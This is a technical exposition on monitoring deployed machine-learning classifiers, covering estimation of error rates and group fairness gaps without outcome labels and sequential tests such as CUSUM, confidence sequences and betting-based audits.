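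If an alarm means that more scores lie above a fixed threshold, staff will have more cases to handle whether or not the flags are right. Judging accuracy requires either outcomes or further assumptions. For example, a team can estimate errors from unlabelled data if it assumes that the chance of the outcome for given inputs has not changed. A team that gets an alarm can also obtain outcomes early for a small sample. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the records that look most unlike the old data. This quickly shows whether the model fails on those records, but their error rate will tend to overstate the overall error rate because they are the most unusual cases.

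## Estimating errors and group gaps without outcomes

A lender can't tell from an alarm about inputs how many of its current decisions are wrong, and by the time the defaults arrive it may have approved another year's worth of loans. Other outcomes are also slow to appear. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, note that a bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a customer's report, and that a subscription service learns that a customer has left only after a period of inactivity. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate a model's current errors from its inputs, its scores and old labelled data. Every such method must assume something about how inputs now relate to outcomes, because nobody can observe that relationship yet.

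### Reweighting the reference data

For example, a model's reference data might contain 800 patients under 65, with an error rate of 10%, and 200 patients aged 65 or over, with an error rate of 25%. The overall error rate is then 13%. If half of this month's patients are 65 or over, weighting each younger reference patient by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each older one by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 gives the reference data the same age mix as the current patients. The weighted error rate, 17.5%, is the estimate for this month.

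A record's weight is the frequency of its inputs in the current data divided by their frequency in the reference data. With dozens of inputs, there are too many combinations to count, so analysts often train a classifier to tell current records from reference ones. If the two samples are the same size, the classifier's odds that a record is current serve as that record's weight.

The method assumes covariate shift, meaning that the chance of the outcome for people with given inputs has not changed. It also requires the reference data to include every kind of person the model now scores. If 95% of this month's patients were 65 or over, the estimate would depend almost entirely on the 200 older patients in the reference data. If the hospital had begun to admit children, no weighting of the adults in the reference data could show how well the model works for children.

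Faults in the data break the first assumption even when the population is stable. Leest and colleagues tested reweighting on a model that predicts which users of a music-streaming service will leave. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate. When they made less active users more common, the reweighted estimate was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 when they assumed no change. They then imitated a failed data join by setting the recorded activity of half the users to zero. The reweighted estimate was now off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming no change, because reweighting treated active users with missing records like people who had stopped listening.

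### Reading accuracy off the scores

Calibrated scores let you estimate a model's errors without outcomes. If a model flags 1,000 people and their scores average 0.6, about 600 of them should have the outcome, so its expected precision is 60%. With 1,000 people, chance can move the actual precision about 3 percentage points either way.

The same reasoning gives the other error rates. Suppose the model did not flag another 4,000 people, whose scores average 0.05. About 200 of them should have the outcome. The estimated true positive rate is then 600 out of 800, or 75%, and the estimated false positive rate is 400 out of 4,200, or 9.5%. The true positive rate is more sensitive to errors in the scores. If the unflagged people really have a 10% chance of the outcome, the model misses 400 cases and its true positive rate is 60%, even though their scores were off by an average of only five percentage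 points.

*Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) uses this method to check a classifier and states the method's two main assumptions, that the scores are calibrated probabilities and that there is no concept shift. In preliminary experiments on other datasets, the estimates were less accurate when concept shift was present.

Calibrating the scores on reference data before estimating errors can make the scores less well calibrated if the population has since changed. In a simulated example in *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020), the average difference between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.023 before recalibration. Ordinary recalibration on the old population raised it to 0.047, while recalibration that reweighted the old data to match the new population lowered it to 0.017.

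A different method needs only a threshold on the model's confidence, which for a yes/no prediction is the larger of the two predicted probabilities. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, first measure accuracy on the reference data. If it is 85%, they set the threshold at the confidence level that 85% of the reference predictions exceed. If 78% of current predictions exceed that threshold, they estimate current accuracy at 78%. The method assumes that the share of predictions above the threshold keeps matching the share that are correct, but it does not require a confidence of 0.9 to mean a 90% chance of being right.

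That link weakens when the new cases are unlike anything in the training data. Garg and colleagues found much larger errors when the test data contained subpopulations that were absent from training. Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, explain that a model can be highly confident about a kind of image that was absent from its training data, so estimates based on confidence tend to be too optimistic. They therefore measure how far each new image lies from its 25 nearest training images in the model's internal representation. If that distance exceeds the 99th percentile for the reference data, they count the image as misclassified, however confident the model is. On 13 image tasks, this reduced the estimation error by a median of 27% compared with the best existing method. The rule is deliberately pessimistic and would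 underestimate the accuracy of a model that classifies unfamiliar cases well.

### MOVAL

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that refines these confidence methods. Adjusting all scores by the same rule can make average confidence match overall accuracy while leaving the model too confident about common classes and not confident enough about rare ones. MOVAL therefore adjusts the scores separately for each predicted class, such as each type of skin lesion. It also averages the results of several methods.

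Li and colleagues tested it on six image tasks in 6,572 settings. The table gives the average error of the estimates, in percentage points, for the three tasks that involved classifying whole images.

| Measure estimated | Best earlier method | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| AUROC | 10.3 | 8.1 |
| F1 score | 20.6 | 14.8 |
| True positive rate | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| Precision | 27.3 | 24.1 |

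The accuracy estimates are good enough to reveal a large drop. The precision estimates are not much use, because an estimate of 60% with a typical error of 24 points could come from a good model or a bad one. These averages include many rare classes (one task has 100 classes), so the estimates may be better for a yes/no model of a common outcome. Li and colleagues advise treating precision estimates as only a rough guide when the outcome is very rare or its frequency has changed, and checking them against a modest labelled sample.

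The kind of shift matters as much as the size of the errors. Most of the classification settings used everyday photographs that the researchers had blurred or otherwise corrupted, and only seven used skin images from other institutions. MOVAL is meant for changes in how images are acquired, such as a new scanner. Li and colleagues ask users to make sure that neither the population nor the labelling standard has changed, which excludes much of what a hospital or lender would want to monitor.

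### Disagreement between models

Different models can fit the same reference data equally well. They tend to agree on familiar cases, where the data constrain their predictions, and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Roschewitz and Glocker describe the simplest way to use this pattern, which is to train two copies of a model from different random starting points and take the share of cases on which they agree as an estimate of accuracy. This fails when the copies make the same mistakes, which may well happen because they are trained on the same data.

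*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement to raise an alarm, without estimating an error rate. Its monitor, D3M, trains a neural network to learn a range of plausible final layers, each of which turns the same internal representation into slightly different predictions. For each of many batches of held-out reference data, D3M samples sets of alternative predictions and records the largest share that differ from the model's own. After deployment, it repeats the calculation on each new batch and raises an alarm if the disagreement is higher than in, say, 90% of the reference batches. This step doesn't need the training data, which helps if privacy rules prevent a hospital from keeping it.

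Nguyen and colleagues first tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. The table gives the share of tests in which each detector raised an alarm after receiving 50 unlabelled records.

| Detector | Heart disease, other hospitals | Everyday photographs, newly collected | Lymph-node slides, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 82% | 83% | 96% |
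| Classifier telling old from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Tests on the model's predictions | 46% | 12% | 87% |

D3M was more consistent than the detectors that only look for a difference in the data, but it did not beat Detectron overall. Its main advantage over Detectron is that it does not need to keep the training data or train further models during monitoring. D3M's heart disease result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points.

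The hospital test used records from general medicine wards and a model that predicts death within 14 days. Nguyen and colleagues trained the model on data from before 2018 and ran it on each later half-year. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few false alarms compared with the other detectors. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures with a growing share of patients from other age groups. Performance fell clearly, and all the detectors, including D3M, detected the shift. Because the first test contained no harmful change and the second was easy, neither shows whether D3M would detect a harmful change over time that a simpler monitor would miss.

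D3M's mathematical guarantee assumes that the true relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Even then, the guarantee fails if the deployed model is poorly trained. The alternative models may already disagree with it so much on reference data that the extra disagreement after a harmful shift doesn't stand out. The chance of detecting the shift is then not much higher than the false alarm rate.

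Disagreement can also be high when the deployed model is right. For example, a perfect model might start to receive patients unlike those in the reference data. It would still classify them all correctly, but other models that fit the reference data could classify them differently, so the monitor would raise a false alarm. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to argue for a different method.

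### Predicting the model's errors

Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to predict the first model's errors. This can be easier than predicting the outcome itself. For example, if the first model works well in general but fails for one kind of person, the second model only has to recognise that kind of person.

The second model learns from labelled records that the first did not train on. In the experiments, it explained only about 10% to 26% of the variation in errors on the artificial shifts described below, so the researchers used its predictions only to separate likely large errors from the rest. Using another set of labelled records, they chose a cutoff above which at least 80% of cases had large errors. After deployment, they tracked the share of people above the cutoff and used a sequential test to decide when the rise was too large to be chance.

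The experiments used artificial shifts, created by leaving some kinds of records out of the training data and gradually bringing them back. A shift counted as harmful if the method's test would have raised an alarm using the true errors. The method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

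The researchers also tested the method on American census data, where the shifts were real. For each state, they trained a model on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, then applied it to the other states and to later years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. The simpler version detected 1% of the harmful shifts. An alarm from this monitor would therefore be strong evidence of a problem. Because the monitor missed about half of the harmful shifts, a year without alarms would be only weak evidence that the model still works.

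The guarantee against false alarms assumes that the share of people the second model wrongly places above the cutoff does not grow after deployment. This assumption held in about half of the experiments, and where it failed, the share often grew by less than one percentage point. These results are reassuring about false alarms, but the guarantee does not cover harmful shifts that the second model fails to detect.

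### Why no method works for every shift

The 1,000 flagged people in the earlier example, whose scores average 0.6, might include 700 from one group and 300 from another, with the same average score in both. The true rate in the smaller group could then fall to 45% while its members' recorded inputs and scores stay the same, perhaps because they have started to receive a better treatment. Then 135 of the 300 would have the outcome instead of 180. Precision would be 45% in that group and 55.5% overall, opening a 15-point gap between the groups.

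The estimate is still 60% for both groups because it uses only the scores, which depend only on the inputs. The other methods fail for the same reason. Reweighting leaves every weight at one, since the current inputs match the reference data. The alternative models disagree as often as before, and the second model predicts the same errors.

A cleverer method could not solve this. Let $Q$ be the distribution of current cases and $f(x)$ the model's prediction for inputs $x$. Then

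$$\text{error rate} = \sum_x Q(x)\,Q(Y \neq f(x) \mid x)$$

Unlabelled data can be used to estimate $Q(x)$, how often each combination of inputs occurs, but they contain no information about the chance that the prediction is wrong for someone with those inputs. Suppose two situations have the same reference data and the same current inputs. In the first, every current outcome matches the prediction, so the error rate is zero. In the second, every current outcome is the opposite of the prediction, so the error rate is 100%. A method that uses only the reference data and the current inputs must give the same estimate in both situations, so it will be wrong by at least 50 percentage points in one of them. More unlabelled records would not fix this, because they only make the estimate of $Q(x)$ more precise.

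Garg and colleagues proved a related result, that finding a model's accuracy on unlabelled data is in general as hard as finding the best possible predictor for those data. Suppose two models differ only for one kind of patient, with the first predicting that these patients will have the outcome and the second that they won't. If we knew both models' accuracy, we could use the difference to calculate how often these patients have the outcome. Repeating this for every kind of patient would give us the whole relation between inputs and outcomes, which the unlabelled data don't contain. So no method can estimate accuracy reliably under every shift.

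The problem also arises in less extreme cases. In the earlier example, the model flags only the group's higher-risk patients, who have a 40% chance of the outcome, and their share of the group doubles to 40%. Under covariate shift, precision is still 40%. Under label shift, the base rate would now be 50%, as calculated earlier, and precision would be 83%. Both explanations fit the reference data and the current inputs perfectly, so choosing between them requires outside knowledge, such as whether an epidemic is under way.

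Weaker assumptions are sometimes enough. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) allows the outcome and a few inputs to change together, as long as the other inputs keep the same distribution among people who share those few inputs and the outcome. For instance, customer losses might rise in some states and fall in others, while departing customers in each state behave much as they did before. An analyst can then use current customers' behaviour to estimate how many in each state will leave. The method works only if the remaining inputs differ enough between people with and without the outcome, and it would miss a change in how departing customers behave. On real shifts, it reduced the error of performance estimates by up to 66% compared with standard methods.

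### Estimates for separate groups

Scores can be calibrated for a whole population but miscalibrated for every group in it. If 500 flagged people in each of two groups have an average score of 0.6, and the true rates are 70% and 50%, the overall rate is 60%, which matches the average score. An estimate based on these scores would put the gap in precision at zero when it is 20 points, even on the day of deployment.

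Pfohl and colleagues give a condition that would help to prevent this. People with the same inputs must have the same chance of the outcome, regardless of group. If the model's scores also equal that chance, they are calibrated in every group. The condition fails when the inputs leave out something that affects the outcome and differs between groups, such as how easily people can get follow-up care.

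A team can calibrate the scores separately for each group, much as MOVAL does for each predicted class, but small groups have few outcomes to calibrate on. If the reference data include 50 flagged people from a group, a precision estimate of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The calibration can also become outdated for just one group, as it would have for men in the Veterans Affairs pneumonia model.

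The error in an estimated group gap also depends on whether the two groups' estimates are wrong in the same direction. If both estimates are 5 points too high, the estimated gap is correct, but if one is 5 points too high and the other 5 points too low, the gap is off by 10 points. A small average error across the whole population, like MOVAL's 3 points for accuracy, does not show which case applies.

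Few studies test these estimates by demographic group. The main experiments on D3M, the error estimator and MOVAL do not report how well each method estimates gaps between groups. Amoukou and colleagues came close to such a test with a model, trained on celebrity photographs, that did badly on blond men. Their monitor detected the shift when blond men became more common, but this does not show that it would detect the model becoming worse for that group.

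*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) tests estimates of performance by sex, race or ethnicity, and age, using hospital records from the public database MIMIC-IV. Its method combines some labelled records with unlabelled ones. The average error of its estimates was 5.3 times smaller for sex, 2.6 times smaller for race and 2.4 times smaller for age than with the labelled records alone. However, the method applies one estimated relation between scores and outcomes to every group, so it could miss a gap between groups that have the same scores but different outcomes.

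A small number of real outcomes can reveal changes that are not visible in unlabelled data. In the earlier example, where the true rate among flagged people in one group fell from 60% to 45%, outcomes for about 85 of them would give an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If specialists can establish the outcome by re-reading an image or reviewing a file, a team could have those 85 results within days. A lender, however, has to wait to see whether its borrowers repay.

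## Testing continuously as outcomes arrive

Once outcomes arrive, a team can compare a model's current error rate with its rate on the reference data, without assuming any particular kind of shift. Repeating the comparison as more outcomes come in makes a false alarm more likely. When nothing has changed, a significance test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in twenty. A team that tests each month's new outcomes separately therefore has a $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%, chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If it tests fifteen group measures every month, it should expect $15 \times 12 \times 0.05 = 9$ false alarms a year.

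Pooling all the outcomes since deployment and retesting the total makes false alarms build up more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data, but each test is still another chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated this on simulated yes/no data with a constant true rate of 60%. They calculated an ordinary lower bound on the rate, which should be wrong 10% of the time, at 100 sample sizes between 20 and 1,000. At any single size, it was wrong about 10% of the time, but the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10% and kept growing.

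A team can limit its total risk of a false alarm by making each test stricter than the last. If it allows a 2.5% risk on the first test and halves the allowance each time, the total stays below 5%, but by the twelfth test the allowance is about 0.001%. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that bounds corrected this way stop getting tighter as data accumulate. Lowering the allowance more slowly works better, but not as well as a sequential test, which a team can check after every new outcome without raising its false alarm rate.

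### Control charts, cumulative sums and adaptive windows

Factories faced this problem long before hospitals did. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) cites work by Walter Shewhart in 1925 and E. S. Page in 1954 as among the earliest on the subject. Shewhart's control chart plots a measure at regular intervals and raises an alarm when a point falls outside fixed limits, usually three standard errors from the normal level.

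Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% and receives 400 outcomes a month. The standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so the upper limit is 14.5%. If nothing changes, the observed monthly error rate exceeds the limit by chance about once in 740 months. This average time to a false alarm is called the average run length. If the underlying error rate rises to 12%, the observed rate exceeds the limit in only about 6% of months, so the average detection delay (the time from the change to the alarm) is about 16 months. A jump to 16% would usually trigger an alarm in the first month.

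Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects small lasting changes sooner by adding them up. Let $e_t$ be the month's error rate in percent. The team calculates

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - 10.75)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds 7.5. At an error rate of 10%, the sum tends to fall back to zero. At 12%, it grows by an average of 1.25 a month and reaches the limit in about seven months. The average run length is about 930 months, so for this small rise the CUSUM is better than the control chart in both respects. Lowering the limit to 6 would shorten the delay to between five and six months, but it would also cut the average run length to about 340 months. Every monitoring method involves this trade between false alarms and delay.

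These figures assume that the team knows the original error rate exactly. If the true rate was 10.5% instead of 10%, the CUSUM's average run length falls from 930 months to about 85, because the CUSUM also accumulates the extra half point. A baseline estimated from 1,000 reference cases could easily be off by that much.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) applies a CUSUM to group gaps, with a limit of 0.1, in 21 combinations of model and dataset. Nine triggered an alarm within two steps of deployment because the gap was too large from the start. Five triggered one seven or eight steps into a simulated shift, and seven never did. In one of those seven, the gap grew from 0.01 to a peak of about 0.13, but the excess over the limit did not accumulate enough to trigger an alarm before monitoring ended. The researchers chose the size of each shift, so the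 counts illustrate how a CUSUM behaves but don't estimate how often it misses real gaps. *KAISEN* also uses a CUSUM on group gaps, and reports both average run length and detection delay. Both figures are needed because a monitor that never raises an alarm has a perfect run length but detects no shifts.

The surgical study at Veterans Affairs used an adaptive window, a detector that keeps a list of recent errors and splits it at many points after each new outcome. If the average errors before and after any split differ by more than chance would explain, the detector raises an alarm and drops the older part. The list grows while the model is stable, which makes small changes easier to detect. After an alarm, it contains mostly new data, which are useful for recalibration. However, the worse error rate then becomes the baseline, so the detector should be used with a fixed limit on the error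 rate.

### Comparing bounds on past and current errors

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their test to raise an alarm only when the error rate has risen by more than the tolerance $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$. The team first uses the reference data to calculate an upper bound $U$ on the model's original error rate. As outcomes arrive, it calculates a lower bound $L_t$ on the current rate. Unlike an ordinary confidence bound, $L_t$ is valid at all times at once, so the chance that it ever exceeds the true rate is at most, say, 2.5%. The team raises an alarm when

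$$L_t > U + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

If the shift is harmless, the method raises an alarm only when one of the two bounds is wrong. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long monitoring continues. The method works for any kind of shift and any measure of loss that has a maximum, such as the error rate or the Brier score.

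In one simulation, the model misses 33% of people who have the outcome and wrongly flags 6% of those who don't. At a base rate of 25%, its error rate is 12.7%. The researchers tolerated a rise of up to 5 percentage points, which the model exceeds once the base rate passes about 44%. They tried 20 base rates between 10% and 90%, with up to 2,000 new cases arriving in batches of 50, and repeated each simulation 250 times. The more harmful the shift, the more often the test detected it and the fewer cases it needed.

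The reference sample limited what the test could detect. With 1,000 reference cases, $U$ was about 2.5 points above the estimated error rate, so an alarm required a lower bound above roughly 20.2%. An error rate of 19% would be harmful by the researchers' definition, but the test would seldom raise an alarm, even after millions of new cases. A larger reference sample would remedy this. A better formula for $U$ also helps, since the simplest one would have added about 4.3 points instead of 2.5.

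Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. Unaltered images did not trigger the test in any of 50 runs. Moving the digits within the frame did the most consistent harm of the distortions they tried, although it looks the least serious to a human reader.

### Testing a group gap by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a sequential test for differences between groups. They imagine a sceptic who bets that the model treats two groups differently. The sceptic starts with a wealth of 1. At each step, the model scores one person from each group, and the sceptic's wealth becomes

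$$K_t = K_{t-1}\,\bigl(1 + \lambda_t(\hat Y_t^0 - \hat Y_t^1)\bigr)$$

where $\hat Y_t^0$ and $\hat Y_t^1$ are the model's predictions for the two people and $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet. For yes/no flags, the difference is 1 if the model flags only the person from the first group, −1 if it flags only the other person, and 0 if it treats them alike. The test rejects fairness when the sceptic's wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% test.

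If the model flags both groups equally often, the average difference is zero and each bet is fair, so the sceptic's average wealth stays at 1. Suppose the sceptic's wealth eventually reached 20 in more than 5% of such tests, and the sceptic always stopped there. Those tests alone would bring the average above $0.05 \times 20 = 1$, which is impossible with fair bets. So if the model is fair, the chance that the sceptic's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, even if the sceptic checks after every pair. This result is called Ville's inequality.

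With a fair model, the sceptic's wealth usually shrinks. At a constant bet of 0.25, a win followed by a loss leaves $1.25 \times 0.75 = 0.94$ of the original wealth. Average wealth stays at 1 only because a few lucky runs produce very large gains.

Now suppose the model flags 30% of the first group and 20% of the second. It flags only the first person in $0.3 \times 0.8 = 24\%$ of pairs and only the second in $0.7 \times 0.2 = 14\%$. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the logarithm of the sceptic's wealth grows by an average of

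$$0.24\,\ln 1.25 + 0.14\,\ln 0.75 \approx 0.0133$$

per pair. Since $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$, the sceptic needs about 226 pairs at this average growth. Luck matters a great deal, and the standard deviation is about 170 pairs.

The size of the bet matters too.

| Bet size $\lambda$ | Pairs needed at average growth |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 660 |
| 0.10 | about 370 |
| 0.25 | about 226 |
| 0.50 | about 11,000 |

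If the sceptic bets too little, the winnings grow slowly, and betting too much loses almost all of them. The best bet size isn't known in advance, so Chugg and colleagues start $\lambda$ at zero and adjust it after every pair, keeping it between −0.5 and 0.5. A negative value is a bet that the model favours the other group. The bets are fair only if the sceptic chooses each one before seeing the next pair.

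The same test works for true positive rates if the team uses only people who had the outcome. Detecting a gap between rates of 80% and 70% also takes about 226 pairs. But with a base rate of 10%, the team needs about 2,260 people from each group to find 226 who had the outcome, and it must wait for those outcomes to arrive.

Chugg and colleagues tried the betting test on credit card, census and health insurance data, where the gaps between groups were about 3, 9 and 6 points. They compared it with a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels to see how large a gap chance would produce. When they repeated the permutation test on each new batch without correction, it occasionally detected a gap sooner than the betting test, but only at settings where it also raised an alarm for a fair model more than half the time. With the halving correction, the permutation test was usually slower.

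The researchers also replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting test kept its false alarm rate under the limit, while the corrected permutation test's rate sometimes exceeded 10%. The experiments are good evidence against repeating ordinary tests, but they do not show that betting is better than a CUSUM, because the researchers did not compare it with other sequential tests.

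A further experiment sampled people from some regions more often than others and used weighting to correct for this. The test took longer but kept its guarantee. This approach is useful to a team that can check only a sample of files, as long as the team knows each file's chance of selection.

### Allowing a tolerated gap

A test of exact equality will eventually detect even a trivial gap. To allow a gap of $\varepsilon$, the sceptic splits the starting wealth between two games, with multipliers

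$$1 + \lambda(\hat Y^0 - \hat Y^1 - \varepsilon) \quad\text{and}\quad 1 + \lambda(\hat Y^1 - \hat Y^0 - \varepsilon)$$

One game is a bet that the first group's rate is more than $\varepsilon$ higher than the second's, and the other is a bet that the second's is more than $\varepsilon$ higher than the first's. If each game starts with a wealth of 1, the test rejects when the wealth in either game reaches $2/\alpha$, which is 40 for a 5% test.

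Implementations of this version must keep $\lambda$ at or above zero. The paper's range includes negative values, but with a negative $\lambda$ the sceptic would be betting that the gap is smaller than the tolerance. The sceptic's wealth would then grow when the model is perfectly fair, and the test would reject the model.

Allowing a tolerance makes detection much slower. With selection rates of 30% and 20% and a tolerance of 5 points, the best fixed bet is about 0.13, and the sceptic needs about 1,100 pairs instead of 226. Only the 5 points above the tolerance now count as evidence, and the number of pairs needed grows with the inverse square of that excess.

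In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) use a different test, which compares how well the data fit a gap inside the tolerance and a gap outside it. It can end in a finding of compliance as well as a finding of violation. They met the same difficulty when the true gap was close to the tolerance, because the test often ran out of data before reaching either finding. Testing true positive rates also took more data than testing selection rates. The test draws from a fixed pool of records, which suits an audit better than monitoring, and they do not claim exact guarantees for its stopping limits.

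*Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) proposes lightweight fairness monitors that run alongside a deployed system. *FairMon* (2026) presents a tool that plots measures such as each group's true and false positive rates and lets users write their own fairness limits. Someone who watches such a plot every day is testing repeatedly, so a line crossing its limit is not yet a reliable alarm. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) distinguishes estimates that are probably right at any given step from estimates that are probably right at every step at once. An alarm that staff can check at any time requires the second kind.

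### Testing several groups and measures

A team with fifteen group measures can run fifteen betting tests and raise an alarm when any of them reaches $15/0.05 = 300$. The chance of even one false alarm over the whole deployment is then at most 5%, whereas monthly tests would produce nine false alarms a year. Since $\ln 300$ is only about 1.9 times $\ln 20$, the sceptic in the earlier example needs about 430 pairs instead of 226.

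With several groups, a team must also choose which groups to compare. Chugg and colleagues put the groups in a row and compare each with the next, so five groups need four tests instead of ten. If each group equals the next, all five are equal. However, suppose the selection rates are 20%, 22.5%, 25%, 27.5% and 30%, in that order. The largest gap is 10 points, but neighbouring groups differ by only 2.5, and detecting such a small difference takes several thousand pairs. Testing all ten combinations works better here, because although it raises the wealth limit from 80 to 200, detecting the gap between the 20% and 30% groups then takes only about 400 pairs.

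### Changes after a long good history

When a model's error rate drifts, the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. This can make a model that has worked well for years harder to monitor than a new one, because the earlier cases keep the average low. Suppose the error rate is 10% for the first 5,000 cases and then jumps to 20%, with a tolerance of 5 points. The average reaches 15% only after another 5,000 cases, and the test needs still more cases to allow for chance.

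The betting test has a similar problem. If the model flags 25% of both groups for 1,000 pairs, a sceptic who always bets 0.25 will typically have about six millionths of the starting wealth left. If the rates then become 30% and 20%, the sceptic needs about 1,140 more pairs to reach 20 times the starting wealth, compared with 226 without the fair period. Adjusting the bet reduces the loss, because a sceptic who finds no gap soon bets very little, but the sceptic then needs time to raise the bet once a gap appears. Chugg and colleagues say that a late change leaves the detection rate the same up to constants, but their proof allows the delay to be as long as the fair period before the change.

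Shekhar and Ramdas analyse the delay when a detector looks for any change, however small. If the detector uses a single sequence of confidence intervals starting at deployment, the delay eventually grows roughly with the square root of the length of the history before the change, so four times as much history doubles the delay. To shorten it, they also calculate intervals backwards from the latest observation, so that a recent change can show up before older data dilute it. The detector raises an alarm when the forward and backward intervals no longer overlap.

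The detector's expected delay does not keep growing with the length of the good period before a change. In one simulated run, the average rose by 0.4 standard deviations after 800 observations, and the detector raised an alarm 464 observations later. The main drawbacks are that it needs more computation and has a weaker guarantee, which limits how often false alarms occur but no longer limits the chance of ever having one.

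If each interval has an error probability of $\alpha$, the average run length is at least about $1/(2\alpha)$ observations. Shekhar and Ramdas suggest 0.001 as a rough value for $\alpha$, which guarantees only about 500 observations. For a model with 400 outcomes a month, that is five weeks. To guarantee an average of five years between false alarms, a team would have to set $\alpha$ at about 0.00002. (The true run length may be much longer than the guarantee.)

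A simpler remedy is to start a new test at regular intervals, such as every quarter, to limit how much data from earlier good performance each test includes. If four independent tests a year each have up to a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is up to 19%. Each new test should still compare current errors with the original reference data.

### Distinguishing covariate shift from concept shift

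*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses betting to separate shifts that a system can adjust for from those that it can't. The method ranks the size of the model's error on each new case among its errors on the reference data. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. A bettor wagers that the ranks will be unusually high or low, and growth in the bettor's wealth is evidence of a change.

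A second monitor uses only the inputs, and tests for changes in how far each new case lies from its nearest neighbours in the earlier data. When it detects a change, WATCH starts reweighting the reference errors to match the current mix of cases. The main monitor then compares new errors with those expected for the current patients. The results from both monitors together suggest what caused a change.

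| Input monitor | Main monitor | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, which WATCH has adjusted for |
| Detects a change | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to adjust for |
| Detects no change | Alarm | Concept shift |

In an experiment with American medical spending data, researchers changed the mix of people after the first 500 of 3,000 cases. The model's prediction intervals were meant to contain 90% of outcomes, and they still did after the change. A standard version of the test raised an unnecessary alarm, while WATCH adjusted to the new mix and raised no alarm.

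They also measured how many cases it took to detect a concept shift, averaged over 200 runs. One comparison limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, and the other set an average run length of 20,000 cases.

| Data | WATCH, 1% limit | Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1% limit | WATCH, run length 20,000 | Podkopaev and Ramdas, run length 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
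| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was three to five times faster under the 1% limit. With the run-length target, its advantage was smaller and disappeared for bicycle rentals. The table also shows how much a lifetime guarantee can slow detection, since the method by Podkopaev and Ramdas was about four to five times faster without one.

The comparison is not quite even, because Podkopaev and Ramdas's method used only whether each outcome fell inside the prediction interval, whereas WATCH used the size of every error. The researchers also set the tolerance in Podkopaev and Ramdas's method to zero, which removes the main reason to choose it despite its being slower. WATCH has no tolerance, so even a trivial concept shift can eventually trigger it. A shift that makes the model more accurate can also trigger it, because WATCH bets in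 both directions.

The adjustment can also hide harm. If a hospital admits more patients whose outcomes are hard to predict, the model's error rate rises, but WATCH may not raise an alarm because it adjusts for the larger errors expected in these patients. WATCH widens its prediction intervals instead, while the model's own predictions stay the same. A hospital that relies on those predictions needs a separate limit on the error rate.

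The suggested causes are least reliable for compound shifts. If new kinds of patients arrive and a new treatment changes their outcomes at the same time, both monitors may raise an alarm, a pattern the table lists as extreme covariate shift. An alarm can also mean that WATCH has estimated the weights badly, since its guarantee assumes they are correct.

### Delayed and batched outcomes

Sequential tests still work when outcomes arrive late, but they detect changes later by the length of that delay. If a bank waits twelve months to record a default and its test then needs three months of outcomes, the alarm comes fifteen months after the change.

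Outcomes may also take different amounts of time to arrive. A hospital learns of a readmission on the day it happens, but it can record "not readmitted" only after 30 days. If it adds each result to the test as soon as it is known, the newest data will contain only readmitted patients, and the model will seem to miss far more patients than it does. The hospital should instead add every patient 30 days after discharge, whether or not they were readmitted.

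Podkopaev and Ramdas's bounds can take outcomes in batches, so a hospital that receives records monthly can update the test once a month, though the test can't raise an alarm between batches. WATCH puts the cases in a batch into random order and processes them one at a time.

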